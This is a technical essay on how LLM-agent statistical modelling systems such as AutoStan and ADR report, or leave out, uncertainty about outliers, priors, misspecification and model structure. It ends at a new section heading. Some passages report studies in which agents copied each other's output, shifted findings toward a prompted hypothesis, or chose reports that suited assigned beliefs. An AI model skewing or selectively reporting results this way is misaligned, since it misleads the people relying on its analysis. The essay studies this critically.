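In the mixture, every observation has the same chance of being an outlier, regardless of its x value or whether its neighbours are outliers. Outliers are modelled as scattering evenly above and below the same curve as the other observations, with a standard deviation of 10. If most outliers lay above the curve, or at one end of the x range, this part of the model would be wrong.

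Hogg, Bovy and Lang (2010), in *Data analysis recipes*, a guide to fitting lines to scientific data, defend the deliberate use of a rough outlier component like this one. They accept that a normal distribution for bad points "must be wrong in detail" but argue that the benefit comes from modelling the bad points at all. An analyst can therefore use the mixture to keep outliers from distorting the mean function without believing its description of them, but the code doesn't show which assumptions the analyst believes and which are only convenient.

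### From draws to statements

Each MCMC draw gives a value for all nine parameters, so an analyst can calculate any quantity of interest from it. The table shows four invented draws, with the curve and the spread calculated at x = 3. The last column is for an observation at x = 3 with y = 4.

| Draw | omega | mu(3) | sigma(3) | pi | Chance that the observation is an outlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
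| 1 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 1.05 | 5.5% | 89% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.20 | 7.0% | 60% |
| 3 | 1.22 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 6.2% | 97% |
| 4 | 1.21 | −0.05 | 1.12 | 5.0% | 79% |

Dürr's run of four chains has 120,000 such rows. The middle 90% of the omega column is a 90% credible interval for the frequency, and converting each omega to 2π/omega gives an interval for the period without refitting. Computing the mu column at many values of x gives a band for the curve, and doing the same for sigma gives a band for the spread. A histogram of the pi column shows the posterior for the outlier share. The average of the last column, 81% here, is the posterior probability that this observation is an outlier.

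Keeping each row together matters because the parameters vary together. Hogg and colleagues point out that data usually determine some combinations of a line's slope and intercept much better than either number alone. Likewise, each of the cubic's four coefficients can have a wide interval while the curve sigma(x) is well determined wherever there are plenty of observations. A band for sigma(x) is therefore more informative than four separate intervals, and plugging the ends of those intervals into the formula does not produce it.

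A band made by taking the middle 90% of the draws separately at each x has a 90% posterior probability of containing the true curve at any one x. The probability that it contains the whole curve is lower.

### Spread and uncertainty about the spread

A value of 1.1 for sigma(3) describes how far responses scatter around the curve at x = 3, while a credible interval for sigma(3) shows how precisely the data determine that value. The two are easy to confuse because plots can show either one as a shaded region.

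Suppose the observations near x = 3 are worth 50 direct measurements at that point, or 5,000. With a true standard deviation of 1.1, the usual large-sample formulas give roughly these results:

| | 50 measurements | 5,000 measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for the curve, mu(3) | ±0.26 | ±0.03 |
| 90% interval for the spread, sigma(3) | 0.92 to 1.28 | 1.08 to 1.12 |
| Range that holds 90% of ordinary responses | ±1.8 | ±1.8 |

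Only the first two rows narrow with more data.

The shaded regions in Dürr's plots cover two fitted standard deviations on either side of the fitted mean. They show the spread of ordinary observations, but not how uncertain the curve and sigma(x) are or how often outliers occur.

A plot of TabPFN's 90% predictive interval appears beside them. The two plots are nearly comparable, though apparently by coincidence, because the shaded region also holds about 90% of the mixture's predictions at any x. A range of two standard deviations either way would hold 95% of a normal distribution, but the mixture gives 6% of its probability to the wide outlier component, most of which lies outside the region.

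### The probability that an observation is an outlier

Hogg and colleagues first give each observation a hidden label, good or bad. With 500 observations there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, too many to add up one at a time. But the labels are independent once the parameters are fixed, so the sum over all the sets reduces to the mixture formula, which has a two-term sum for each observation.

That step removes the labels, so a mixture doesn't automatically show which points are outliers. *Fast, Slow, Early, Late* (2021), a study of massive galaxies, fits galaxy spectra with a mixture of this kind. It multiplies the measurement uncertainty of outlying pixels by 50 and typically finds that 0.1% of pixels are outliers, but it doesn't identify which ones.

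Bayes' theorem recovers the labels afterwards. For an observation with residual r,

P(outlier | r) = pi Normal(r; 0, 10) / [(1 − pi) Normal(r; 0, sigma) + pi Normal(r; 0, 10)]

With pi = 0.06 and sigma = 0.5, the outlier component contributes 0.06 × 0.0394 = 0.0024 to the density at a residual of 1.5, and the ordinary component contributes 0.94 × 0.0089 = 0.0083. The probability that the observation is an outlier is therefore 0.0024 / 0.0107, or 22%. This probability is 2% at a residual of 1.0 and 90% at 2.0. It passes 50% at 1.70, or 3.4 standard deviations. About seven in 10,000 ordinary observations have a residual larger than that.

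Many analysts use a fixed cutoff instead. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025) offers sample wording for reporting one, in which the researchers removed reaction times more than three standard deviations from the mean of their condition, affecting 2.5% of trials. This is clear and easy to reproduce, but in the example above the same rule would keep a residual of 1.49 at full weight and discard one of 1.51, even though the mixture gives them outlier probabilities of 21% and 23%.

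These probabilities are accurate only if the variance function is. A residual of 2.0 has a 90% chance of being an outlier where sigma is 0.5, but a 3% chance at x = 3, where the true standard deviation is 1.1. Even a small error in sigma matters for residuals near the boundary between outliers and ordinary points. If sigma is 0.45 rather than 0.5, the probability for a residual of 1.5 rises from 22% to 42%, and if sigma is 0.55, it falls to 13%. Averaging over the draws takes this uncertainty into account, which a calculation from single best estimates would not do. In Hogg and colleagues' exercise with 20 data points, halving the stated measurement uncertainties likewise makes the posterior for the share of bad points much worse.

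AutoStan doesn't require its agent to calculate the probability that each training point is an outlier, and Dürr reports no such probabilities. They would all be close to 100% for the points he shifted by 10 units or more, so leaving them out makes little difference there. The probabilities would be more useful in a real dataset, where someone may want to check the doubtful records.

### Student-t noise as an alternative

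The agent's earlier models for these data dealt with outliers through Student-t noise, whose density is proportional to

[1 + r² / (nu sigma²)]^(−(nu + 1)/2)

The shape parameter nu controls how heavy the tails are. Martin and Mortlock (2024), in *An approach to robust Bayesian regression in astronomy*, translate it into an outlier fraction, the share of values more than three times sigma from the centre. This fraction is 20% for nu = 1 and 5.8% for nu = 3, and it approaches the normal distribution's 0.27% as nu increases. So nu implies a rate of extreme values, but the model has no separate group of outliers.

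The two approaches also treat moderate residuals differently. The table shows each observation's weight in fitting the curve, relative to an observation exactly on the curve. Both models have sigma = 0.5, and the Student-t has nu = 4.

| Residual | Outlier probability in the mixture | Weight in the mixture | Weight with Student-t noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 78% | 31% |
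| 2.0 | 90% | 10% | 20% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 0.3% | 1% |

Student-t noise gradually reduces the weight of observations as they get farther from the mean, starting with quite ordinary ones, whereas the mixture leaves ordinary observations at almost full weight and then reduces the weight sharply over a short distance.

Either a Student-t distribution or a contamination mixture may be a good enough noise model for estimating the curve. Martin and Mortlock simulated data from a contamination mixture, with 10% of points drawn from a normal distribution with ten times the usual standard deviation. Their Student-t regression recovered the correct coefficients even though its noise assumption was false, while a version with normal noise gave biased ones. They say they chose the Student-t because it makes the regression robust, "not because we believe that the data intrinsically follows this distribution".

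This protection loses some precision when there are no outliers. On normally distributed datasets of 100 points, fixing nu near 1 widened the posterior for the centre by up to about 20%. Estimating nu reduces the loss, because data without outliers are more consistent with large values of nu.

The choice of noise model can change a scientific conclusion. Martin and Mortlock reanalysed 39 quasars to see how the slope of a quasar's X-ray spectrum depends on its brightness relative to a theoretical limit. A standard method with normal noise gave a coefficient of 1.40 ± 0.60, while their method gave 2.00 ± 0.33. Even a reader interested only in that coefficient needs to know which noise model produced it.

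### What the AutoStan paper reports

Dürr writes that AutoStan exposes the mean, the variance profile and the outlier fraction "with posterior uncertainty". The draws contain that uncertainty, but the paper's text gives only single values for this example, about 6% for pi and about 1.2 for omega. Attempt 8, which estimated the outliers' standard deviation instead of fixing it, put pi at about 10%. Without intervals, a reader can't tell whether the two estimates of pi are compatible.

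The football model comes closer to the paper's description. Dürr fitted it to 207 matches from the 2024/25 season of the Bundesliga, Germany's top league. Each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent events. In the usual form of such a model, the logarithm of the expected number of goals is

baseline + own attack − opponent's defence + home advantage (for the home team)

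Dürr plots each club's attack and defence strengths with 90% credible intervals, so a reader can see which clubs, such as Bayern Munich, the data clearly separate from the others.

For home advantage, however, the caption gives single values: 0.39 for Dortmund, 0.33 for Freiburg, 0.32 for Bayern, 0.00 for St. Pauli and −0.01 for Heidenheim. These are on a logarithmic scale, so 0.39 means 48% more goals at home than away against the same opponent. But clubs averaged only 11 or 12 home matches in the training data. If a club scored 20 goals at home and 20 away, the log ratio estimated from its results alone would have a standard error of √(1/20 + 1/20), or about 0.32. The difference between two such clubs would have a standard error of about 0.45, larger than the 0.40 gap between Dortmund and Heidenheim. A model that pools information across clubs can do somewhat better, but the ranking needs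 intervals before anyone draws conclusions from it. Letting home advantage vary by club improved NLPD by only 0.003, which is another reason for caution.

Human analysts often leave out the same information. *Bayesian Analysis Reporting Guidelines* (Kruschke, 2021) cites a review of 99 applied Bayesian analyses. About 56% didn't fully specify their priors, 57% didn't report whether the chains had converged, and 88% didn't test how much the results depended on the prior. Another review found that 27 of 70 epidemiology articles gave no credible intervals.

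### Checking the model against the data

Kruschke recommends a posterior predictive check before interpreting any parameter estimates, because the parameters mean little if the model can't imitate the data. For each of many posterior draws, the analyst simulates a new dataset with the same x values. If the real data differ from the simulated datasets in a respect that matters, the model is wrong in that respect.

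Such a check would expose the false outlier assumption in AutoStan's best model if it counted the training observations that lie between 4 and 9 units from the curve. With pi at 6% and an outlier standard deviation of 10, the simulated datasets would contain about ten of these on average. The real data should contain almost none, because Dürr shifted his outliers by 10 to 15 units. A count of zero would be very unusual under this model. The NLPD scores could hardly have revealed the problem, because the test set contains no outliers.

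The choice of plot affects what a check can reveal. In *Recommendations for visual predictive checks in Bayesian workflow*, Säilynoja, Johnson and colleagues (2025) warn that a smoothed density plot can hide sharp steps and other details. They often prefer a quantile dot plot, which represents a distribution by 100 dots, each standing for 1% of the values. In data like Dürr's, the outliers would appear as about six separate dots.

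A more formal method converts each observation into the predicted probability of a value at or below it. If the predictions are right, these probabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Säilynoja and colleagues plot the cumulative distribution of the probabilities with a band that the curve should leave in only 5% of cases if they are uniform. They use this to test whether a plot represents its data faithfully, but it can also test a model's predictions.

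A plot that pools all 500 observations can miss errors in sigma(x), because overestimates at some values of x can partly cancel underestimates at others. Separate plots for different ranges of x would reveal these errors.

Martin and Mortlock tried Student-t distributions for the measurement errors as well as for the scatter around the line. When they checked the model, the simulated data often contained large outliers and did not resemble the real data, so they went back to normal measurement errors.

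These checks use the same data to fit the model and to judge it, which makes the fit look better than it is. Säilynoja and colleagues mention cross-validation as a remedy. *Visualization in Bayesian workflow* (2017) recommends looking for observations with an unusually large influence on the fit, and extending a model cautiously when a check shows a fault.

### What a full report would add

Kruschke's guidelines ask for the central value of each parameter with a credible interval, and for the type of interval and the probability it contains. The middle 90% of the draws is an equal-tailed interval. The alternative, a highest-density interval, contains the most probable values, and the two differ when a posterior is lopsided. He also asks for R-hat and the effective sample size for every parameter, a justification of the priors, results under other reasonable priors, and code that runs. For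 AutoStan's best model, that would mean the following additions:

| Part of the model | What the paper gives | What a full report would add |
|---|---|---|
| Mean function | Omega near 1.2 and a plot of the fitted curve | An interval for omega and a band for mu(x) |
| Variance function | A cubic for log sigma(x) and a plot of the fitted spread | A band for sigma(x) |
| Outliers | Pi of about 6% and a fixed standard deviation of 10 | The posterior for pi, an outlier probability for each training observation, and results with other fixed values, such as 5 and 20 |
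| Priors | Published Stan files | A reason for each prior and results under alternatives |
| Computation | The number of draws, and an R-hat of 1.52 for a rejected attempt | R-hat and effective sample size for each parameter in the final model |
| Fit | NLPD on the test set | Posterior predictive checks |

An agent could calculate the bands, intervals and outlier probabilities from draws that the program has already produced, and add them to its final report in a few lines of code. Only the alternative priors and the other fixed values for the outliers would need new MCMC runs.

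### Three formulas without uncertainty

The programs from Tedesco and Finazzi's ADR method are as readable as AutoStan's but come with no posterior draws. The shortest one for the simulated curve that divides in two at x = 0.5 is an equal mixture of two normal distributions:

upper curve = −9.911676x³ + 19.820231x² − 7.408399x + 0.001434

lower curve = upper curve − 8.394843 max(x − 0.352661, 0)²

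standard deviation = 0.400441 − 0.319172x

The true upper curve is −10x³ + 20x² − 7.5x, and the true standard deviation is 0.39 − 0.3x, so most of the program's six-decimal constants are right to about two digits. The program's lower curve has the wrong form, but the gap between the two curves is almost correct where the data separate them clearly. At x = 0.8, the gap is 1.68 in both the program and the true process. At x = 1, it is 3.52 in the program and 3.50 in the true process.

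With an interval for the location of the split, a reader would have known not to take 0.352661 literally. Tedesco and Finazzi's large-sample theory can't provide one because it requires two continuous derivatives in every parameter, and the split point doesn't meet that condition. A bootstrap, which Hogg and colleagues recommend when there is no posterior, is more practical. The analyst draws new datasets from the original observations with replacement, fits the same formula to each, and sees how much the constants vary.

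The equal weights are correct above x = 0.5, but the program contains only the number 0.5 for each. A reader can't tell whether the agent estimated the weights and rounded them or assumed they were equal.

The forest-fire program uses no inputs and mixes two distributions. A normal component near zero has a weight of 0.45, and a log-normal component, which has a long upper tail, describes the larger fires. The normal component allows negative burned areas, which are impossible for real fires. It represents fires with no recorded burned area, whose values vary because the makers of the benchmark added random noise to the responses. The formula therefore describes the benchmark data reasonably well, but not the areas that fires actually burn.

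A reader can estimate some of the missing uncertainty. The agent had data on 413 fires, so if the two components barely overlap, the standard error of the weight is about √(0.45 × 0.55/413), or 0.024. That gives a 90% interval from about 0.41 to 0.49.

The inputs that the program leaves out are harder to interpret. If a Bayesian model included temperature, for example, an interval around zero for its coefficient would show how large an effect the data still allow, but a program that omits temperature gives no such limit. The agent also omitted every input from the programs it wrote for the other four training sets from the same data, but this adds only modest support for leaving them out because those sets overlap heavily.

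The toxicity program uses Student-t noise with 5.54 degrees of freedom (nu), which implies an outlier fraction of about 2.7% by Martin and Mortlock's definition. The scale parameter is easy to misread as the standard deviation, which is 25% larger.

The formula for the centre combines a linear term, four products of inputs, and two inputs capped at one, so raising either of those two above one has no further effect through that term. The formula for the logarithm of the scale has a linear term, three squares and one product, so the noise also varies with the inputs. The agent confined the scale to a fixed range and, according to its notes, did so to control predictions for extreme combinations of inputs. These limits are assumptions that the training data cannot test, because they never apply to it.

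The data don't support reporting the degrees of freedom to two decimals, as in 5.54. With 726 training observations, a standard large-sample calculation gives a standard error of about 1.1, even if the rest of the formula is correct. Values from about 4 to 8 would be consistent with the data, and the corresponding outlier fractions fall from 4% to less than 2%.

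## What does the reported posterior uncertainty leave out?

The posterior, p(theta | data, M), gives the probability of each parameter value assuming that the rest of the model, M, is correct. M consists of the program's formulas, priors and hard-coded constants. For AutoStan's best model, it includes a mean function with a single wave, a cubic for log sigma(x) and an outlier standard deviation of 10. A 90% credible interval for the wave's frequency has a 90% probability of containing the true frequency if all of that is correct, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the curve isn't a wave.

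Tedesco and Finazzi's error bound for their ADR method adds up the gap between the true distribution and the closest program the rules allow, how much worse the agent's program fits than the best allowed one, and the effect of random variation in a finite sample. A credible interval measures only the random variation, and only within the one program the agent chose. Limits on program size and running time don't bound how far the agent's search can fall short of the best allowed program.

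### A constant fixed by hand

In attempt 8 on the 500-point dataset, AutoStan's agent estimated the standard deviation of the outliers, sigma_out, and its estimate of the outlier share, pi, was about 10%, or 50 points. In attempt 9 it fixed sigma_out at 10, and pi fell to about 6%, or 30 points. If 30 points were clearly outliers, the 90% interval for pi would be about 4.5% to 8%, which would exclude the estimate from attempt 8.

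The lower figure is correct here because Dürr created the outliers himself. The agent's sigma_out of 10 is more doubtful. If Dürr's shifts are spread evenly between 10 and 15 units, the data support a value of about 12.6, with a 90% interval from roughly 10.4 to 16. The agent's value lies just below that interval, and the final posterior includes no uncertainty about it.

The choice hardly matters for a point 12 units from the curve, but it does for doubtful ones. With pi = 0.06 and sigma = 0.5, the outlier probabilities are:

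| Residual | sigma_out = 5 | sigma_out = 10 | sigma_out = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 35% | 22% | 13% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 90% | 83% |
| 12 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

The agent fixed the value because of label switching. In a chain with the labels swapped, sigma(x) describes the outliers and sigma_out describes the ordinary points, so pi is near 94% instead of 6%. Swapping the labels has little effect on the predictions, but it makes the parameter summaries misleading. If one chain in four is swapped, the average of pi is 28%, a value that none of the chains supports.

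Dürr attributes the R-hat of 1.52 in attempt 10 to chains that alternate between the two arrangements. Another explanation is that one chain was stuck. The version of R-hat now in common use, which is calculated from the ranks of the draws, is 1.53 when three chains agree and the fourth does not overlap them at all.

Dürr treats the two arrangements as equivalent, which they would be if both spreads were constant. By attempt 10, however, sigma(x) varied with x and sigma_out did not, so swapping the labels gives the ordinary points a constant spread. Earlier in the run, letting the spread vary had improved NLPD by about 0.021, which over 500 observations corresponds to a factor of about 30,000 in the likelihood. Unless the priors strongly favour it, the swapped arrangement should have almost no posterior probability, and a chain that stays there is a sampler failure. A lower limit of 3 on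 sigma_out would probably have kept the chains out of that arrangement while still allowing sigma_out to be estimated from the data.

### Priors taken from the data

AutoStan's agent sees the training data before it chooses any priors, and its instructions list tightening priors as a strategy. On a dataset of 20 groups with 40 training observations each, the last change it kept was to tighten the priors based on the data. This lowered NLPD by 0.0004, to 1.4014, even though NLPD was already below the true distribution's 1.4039 on the same test set.

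Using the same data to set a prior and then fit the model makes intervals too narrow. Suppose an estimate from the data alone has a standard error of s, and the agent centres a prior on that estimate with a standard deviation of s. The posterior standard deviation falls to s/√2, or 71% of what it should be, and a nominal 90% interval contains the true value only about 76% of the time. A prior with the same centre but a standard deviation of 10s narrows the interval by just 0.5%. A reader can see a prior's width in the Stan code, but can't tell where its centre came from unless the agent left a comment.

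Dürr considers such priors acceptable when the goal is prediction, because the predictions can still be checked against separate test data. When the goal is to draw conclusions about the parameters, he suggests that the analyst replace the priors with genuine prior beliefs and rerun the sampler. This fixes the priors but not the formulas, which the agent also chose after looking at the data.

Even a prior chosen honestly can influence the result, and an analyst can measure how much by refitting the model with other priors. For the outlier share, arithmetic is enough if someone can mark the outliers by hand. Dürr's small dataset has four outliers among its 68 training points, and the larger one has about 30 among 500.

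| Prior for pi | Posterior mean, 4 outliers in 68 | Posterior mean, 30 outliers in 500 |
|---|---|---|
| All values equally plausible | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| Mean of 10%, worth 10 observations | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| Mean of 1%, worth 100 observations | 3.0% | 5.2% |

With 68 observations, a prior that strongly favors rare outliers more than halves the estimate. With 500, it lowers the estimate by about a sixth. Each posterior's credible interval leaves out the uncertainty about which prior to use.

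### Structure that the process doesn't have

In the run where AutoStan's agent bent the lines at x = 0, it also added other false structure. By attempt 2 it had a model of the correct form, with a straight line for each group and normal noise of the same size throughout, which scored 1.307. In later attempts it adopted Student-t noise, a separate noise level for each group, curved lines and finally the bend. The true process has none of these features, yet the score improved to 1.274, a total gain in log density of 2.5 over the 75 test points.

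The final posterior contains two slopes for each group, one for inputs below zero and one for inputs above. A reader could check whether the interval for the difference between them includes zero, but that interval is valid only if somebody had planned to look for a bend at that point. Suppose an agent tries ten irrelevant additions with independent estimates and keeps the one that looks strongest. Its 90% interval will exclude zero in about 65% of cases, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65. Applying Bayes' theorem to the final program alone does not account for the additions that the agent tried and discarded.

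The agent also fixed the location of the model's bend at x = 0, although the bend doesn't actually exist. When the agent tried to estimate the location, the sampler produced 282 divergences and an R-hat of 1.63, so the agent went back to the fixed value. As with the outlier scale, the posterior leaves out uncertainty about this quantity because the sampler couldn't estimate it reliably.

### The same data, a different run

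Repeating a search shows some of the uncertainty about structure. Tedesco and Finazzi did five runs on the ring-and-clusters data, which had 5,000 observations. They scored each run by the average distance that simulated responses would have to move to match responses from the true distribution. Even a fresh sample from the true distribution scores 0.171, because of random variation.

| Result | Runs | Score |
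|---|---|---|
| Recovered the ring and both clusters | 3 | 0.186 to 0.199 |
| Came close | 1 | 0.266 |
| Nested rings without clusters | 1 | 0.865 |

In the first run, which succeeded, the coefficients that set the direction of the clusters have standard errors of about 0.002. The failed program has rings and no clusters, so it has no such coefficients. The standard errors for its rings could also have been small, and a reader could not have told from them that most runs find a different structure.

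Larger experiments have measured this kind of variation in ordinary research questions. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same trading records for an exchange-traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. The records cover 2,516 trading days from 2015 to 2024 and contain about 7 billion rows. Each agent worked in isolation, because agents in trial runs had found and copied one another's output. All the agents tested the same six hypotheses about how the market had changed and estimated the yearly trends in percent.

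The interquartile range below is the width of the range that holds the middle half of the agents' estimates:

| Measure | Median trend per year | Interquartile range | Most influential choice | Share of variance it explains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted gap between buying and selling prices | −6.21% | 0.43 points | Logarithms or original units | 88% |
| Market efficiency | −0.06% | 2.43 points | Absolute or signed values | 17% |
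| Effect of trades on the price | −10.31% | 10.34 points | Type of measure | 62% |
| Trading volume | 5.84% | 10.69 points | Dollars or shares | 95% |

For trading volume, agents that made the same choice differed little, with interquartile ranges of 0.11 to 0.25 points. Dollar volume and share volume are different quantities, so an interval for one should not be expected to cover the other. The result for market efficiency is more troubling. Some agents measured it by autocorrelation, which is how strongly successive price changes resemble each other. The median trend was +1.6% a year among those that took absolute values and −0.6% among those that kept the signs. A reader with one agent's report would see the result of only one of these choices.

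After the first stage, each AI agent revised its report in response to written reviews by other agents, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. The spread shrank sharply once the agents had read the five top-rated reports, which Gao and Xiao attribute largely to imitation. Agreement between agents is therefore weak evidence that they have found the right model.

Fixing the quantity in advance removes one source of disagreement. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) did this for three datasets and ran 4,946 analyses with four language models. An AI auditor accepted 3,303 of them. One question used US election surveys to test whether people who watch more television news show a closer link between their ideological label and their policy positions. The accepted estimates for this question still ranged from negative to positive, depending on choices such as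 the control variables and how the agents pooled the survey years.

The prompt also affected the answers. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when Bertran and colleagues strongly encouraged the agent to find support for it than when they described it as implausible. Describing it as plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference.

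A stated belief had more influence in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026). The agents fitted 100 models over ten rounds and then chose one to report, which may have given a belief more chances to affect the result. When asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas reported effects that differed by 0.020 on average, compared with 0.028 for human research teams with opposing views. The agents' gap was still 0.008 after the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relationship with welfare attitudes.

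Miao and colleagues logged every model, so they could trace the source of the gap. The two groups' results were nearly identical in the first round, diverged as the groups explored different models, and diverged further when the groups chose reports that suited their assigned beliefs. Inspecting the reports gave little protection, since an AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 reports across four research questions, and most of the human reviewers found no major error in 31 of the 40 reports sampled.

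These numbers don't transfer directly to AutoStan, because its agent has to improve a predictive score, which rules out many choices that a regression study leaves open. But ADR's agents also aimed for predictive accuracy, and one run in five still missed the structure. Dürr reports one run per dataset, so we don't know how often AutoStan would arrive at the same formulas again.

### When every setting of the parameters is wrong

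A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters matches the true process. For example, AutoStan's cubic for log sigma(x) cannot follow the true spread. More data does not correct this error.

To see why, let L(theta) be the average of minus the log likelihood over n observations. The posterior is then

p(theta | data) ∝ p(theta) × exp(−n L(theta))

As n grows, the exponential outweighs the prior, and the probability concentrates around the setting with the lowest expected L. That setting would have the lowest NLPD on unlimited new data if the analyst used it alone for prediction. It is also the closest to the truth in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected loss in log density from using the model in place of the true distribution. With 100 times as much data, the band around AutoStan's sigma(x) would be about a tenth as wide, but it would surround the best cubic, and the true curve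 would lie outside it in many places.

The width of the posterior can be wrong as well. Near its peak, the posterior is approximately normal with covariance H⁻¹/n, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the expected L. The estimate itself, however, would vary from one dataset to another by a different amount. Tedesco and Finazzi's third theorem gives its large-sample covariance as

H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n

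This is called the sandwich covariance. J measures how much the slope of the log likelihood varies between individual observations. If the model is correct, J equals H and the formula reduces to H⁻¹/n, so the posterior has the right width. If the model is wrong, J and H generally differ.

Suppose an analyst has 400 observations from a quiet stretch of x, where the true standard deviation is 0.3, and 100 from a noisy stretch, where it is 1.1. The model estimates a separate mean for each stretch but assumes a single standard deviation. The closest single value is √(0.8 × 0.09 + 0.2 × 1.21), or 0.56.

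| | Quiet stretch | Noisy stretch |
|---|---|---|
| 90% interval from the posterior | ±0.046 | ±0.092 |
| 90% interval from the sandwich covariance | ±0.025 | ±0.181 |
| How often the posterior interval contains the true mean | 99.8% | 60% |

The same false assumption makes one interval almost twice its correct width and the other half its correct width. Collecting more data in the same proportions would shrink all the intervals but would not change the percentages in the last row.

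An analyst can estimate H and J from the data and report the corrected width, but that doesn't move the centre of the interval. In this example the means are right and only their precision is wrong. If the curve for sigma(x) were wrong, a sandwich interval would still be centred on it.

Tedesco and Finazzi's theorem also depends on stable selection, which means that in large samples the agent almost always chooses the same model, whether or not that model is correct. But with 5,000 observations, the five repeated runs didn't all produce the same model. Besides thresholds such as ADR's split point, the theorem excludes parameters at the edge of their allowed range and mixtures whose components the data can't identify. A contamination mixture comes close to being unidentifiable when outliers are very rare, because sigma_out has no effect on the likelihood if pi is zero.

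### Weighting several models

One remedy for relying on a single structure is to keep several and weight them. Each model m gets a score called its evidence, Z, which is its likelihood averaged over its prior. If the models start out equally plausible, their probabilities are

w(m) = Z(m) / [sum of Z over all the models in the pool]

The combined prediction is the average of the models' predictions, using these weights. Uncertainty about a quantity then includes disagreement between models. If two equally weighted models estimate a slope as 1.0 and 1.6, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the combined standard deviation is 0.32.

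If the evidence for the three variance functions in AutoStan's log had differed by the same amount per observation as their test scores did, the cubic would get a weight of 56%, the sine-based curve 42% and the quadratic 2%. The agent's final program contains only the cubic. A weighted set would show more fairly what the data can determine, although the reader would have to check three programs instead of one, and none of the three has the true form.

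Several systems use language models to supply the pool. Domke's *Large Language Bayes* (2025) generates many probabilistic programs from an informal description of the problem and averages their predictions, weighting each program by how well it accounts for the data. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) treats the search as sampling from a posterior over programs. Its algorithm, ModelSMC, keeps a population of candidate models. In each round it favours those with high likelihood, has a language model rewrite some of them, and reweights the results. It estimates the likelihoods with TabPFN, so the selection of readable models depends partly on a black box.

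Wahl and colleagues prove that an idealised version of ModelSMC converges to the correct posterior over models as the population grows without limit. The proof assumes that the language model can generate every model with positive posterior probability, that the likelihoods are exact, and that the weights are bounded. The actual algorithm, however, uses approximate likelihoods and gives its language model earlier programs and feedback on them. The prior over models is also unusual because it is the distribution of programs the language model tends to write. A tendency like BoxLM's choice of logistic growth for the falcon counts would become part of such a prior.

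Evidence also depends on the priors within each model, much more strongly than the posterior does. Suppose the data determine the size of a bend precisely. Making the prior on that size ten times as wide hardly changes its posterior but lowers the model's evidence by a factor of about ten. A 50% probability for the model with the bend would fall to about 9%.

In *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models*, Yuh, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how well evidence identifies the true formula when that formula is among the candidates. For each problem, they added the true formula to 11 proposed by Claude Opus 5.5. With 20 observations, the true formula had the most evidence in 84.8% of runs, while Opus picked it from the same pool in 79.3%. Choosing by evidence instead of letting Opus choose raised the success rate from 18.5% to 63.0% on a set of ecological and statistical problems, but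 lowered it from 90.0% to 78.6% on a set of altered physical laws.

Outside such a test, the true formula may not be in the pool. Yuh and colleagues state that their probabilities apply only within the current pool. In one of their examples, the true formula, 1 − exp(−kx), entered the pool only at the ninth observation, so until then the probabilities added up to 100% across formulas that were all wrong.

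More data can make this worse. If one wrong model beats another by 0.01 in log density per observation, the odds in its favour are about 150 to 1 after 500 observations and more than 10²¹ to 1 after 5,000. The weights then identify the best model in the pool with near certainty, which a reader could easily mistake for near certainty that that model is true.

### Detecting a pool that is too small

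A model's weight only measures how well it does relative to the other models, so finding out that all of them are bad requires comparing their predictions with data. In *Model Discovery Agent*, Murphy (2026) makes this comparison part of the search. His system checks how well the current best model predicts a new experiment, or fits all the data collected so far. If the error is too large, the system prompts a language model for new candidates, calculates their weights and drops the weakest.

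In one simulated chemistry problem, the check failed after 6 experiments. At experiment 8, the system cut its pool from 14 models to six, which it does only when one model has a high weight and a low error. The check failed again after 15 experiments, which led the system to add the law that sharply reduced its error on unseen experiments. The system had therefore been confident at experiment 8 in a pool that turned out to be inadequate.

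This kind of check can catch a model that predicts badly, but not one that predicts well for the wrong reasons. For a reaction that depends on an inhibitor and on temperature, Murphy's system returned the true law multiplied by three extra factors, one each for a second ingredient, the product and the acidity. The formula passed because its error was 0.033, below the limit of 0.05. The extra factors don't hurt the predictions under the conditions the system tested, but a chemist reading the formula could wrongly conclude that acidity affects the reaction.

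The systems of Murphy and of Yuh and colleagues can also choose their next experiment, so they can look for conditions where two candidates give different predictions. AutoStan works with a fixed dataset, so if two formulas give the same predictions wherever it has observations, neither weights nor checks can distinguish them.

The remaining option is to repeat the analysis. Miao and colleagues propose using agents to sample many plausible analyses of the same data, then reporting an m-value, the probability that such an analysis would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. In the human immigration study, 13.5% of the reported analyses fell among the most extreme 5%. Each of their agents took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so repetition is practical for many users. An AutoStan run with 50-minute fits would take much longer.

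Gao and Xiao prefer to list the choices once. One agent lists the defensible options in a published study, a second rejects invalid ones before anyone has seen an estimate, and a third runs every remaining combination. They applied this to ten studies from a management journal. For two studies, no valid combination preserved both the direction and the statistical significance of the main result. For one result in another study, 78% of valid combinations preserved both.

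Either method covers only the choices the agents think of. In the trading experiment, the 150 agents explored a narrower range of methods than human teams had in an earlier study of the same kind, and they did not try some of the humans' approaches. If every agent makes the same assumption, repeating the analysis will not show how much the result depends on it.

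## What does a black-box predictive distribution hide, and how much can be recovered?

An AutoStan program uses one model structure, while TabPFN averages its predictions over many. The average includes some of the uncertainty about structure that a single program's posterior leaves out, but the user doesn't learn which structures went into it. How much of that information anyone can recover depends on how TabPFN makes its predictions.

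### From synthetic datasets to a histogram

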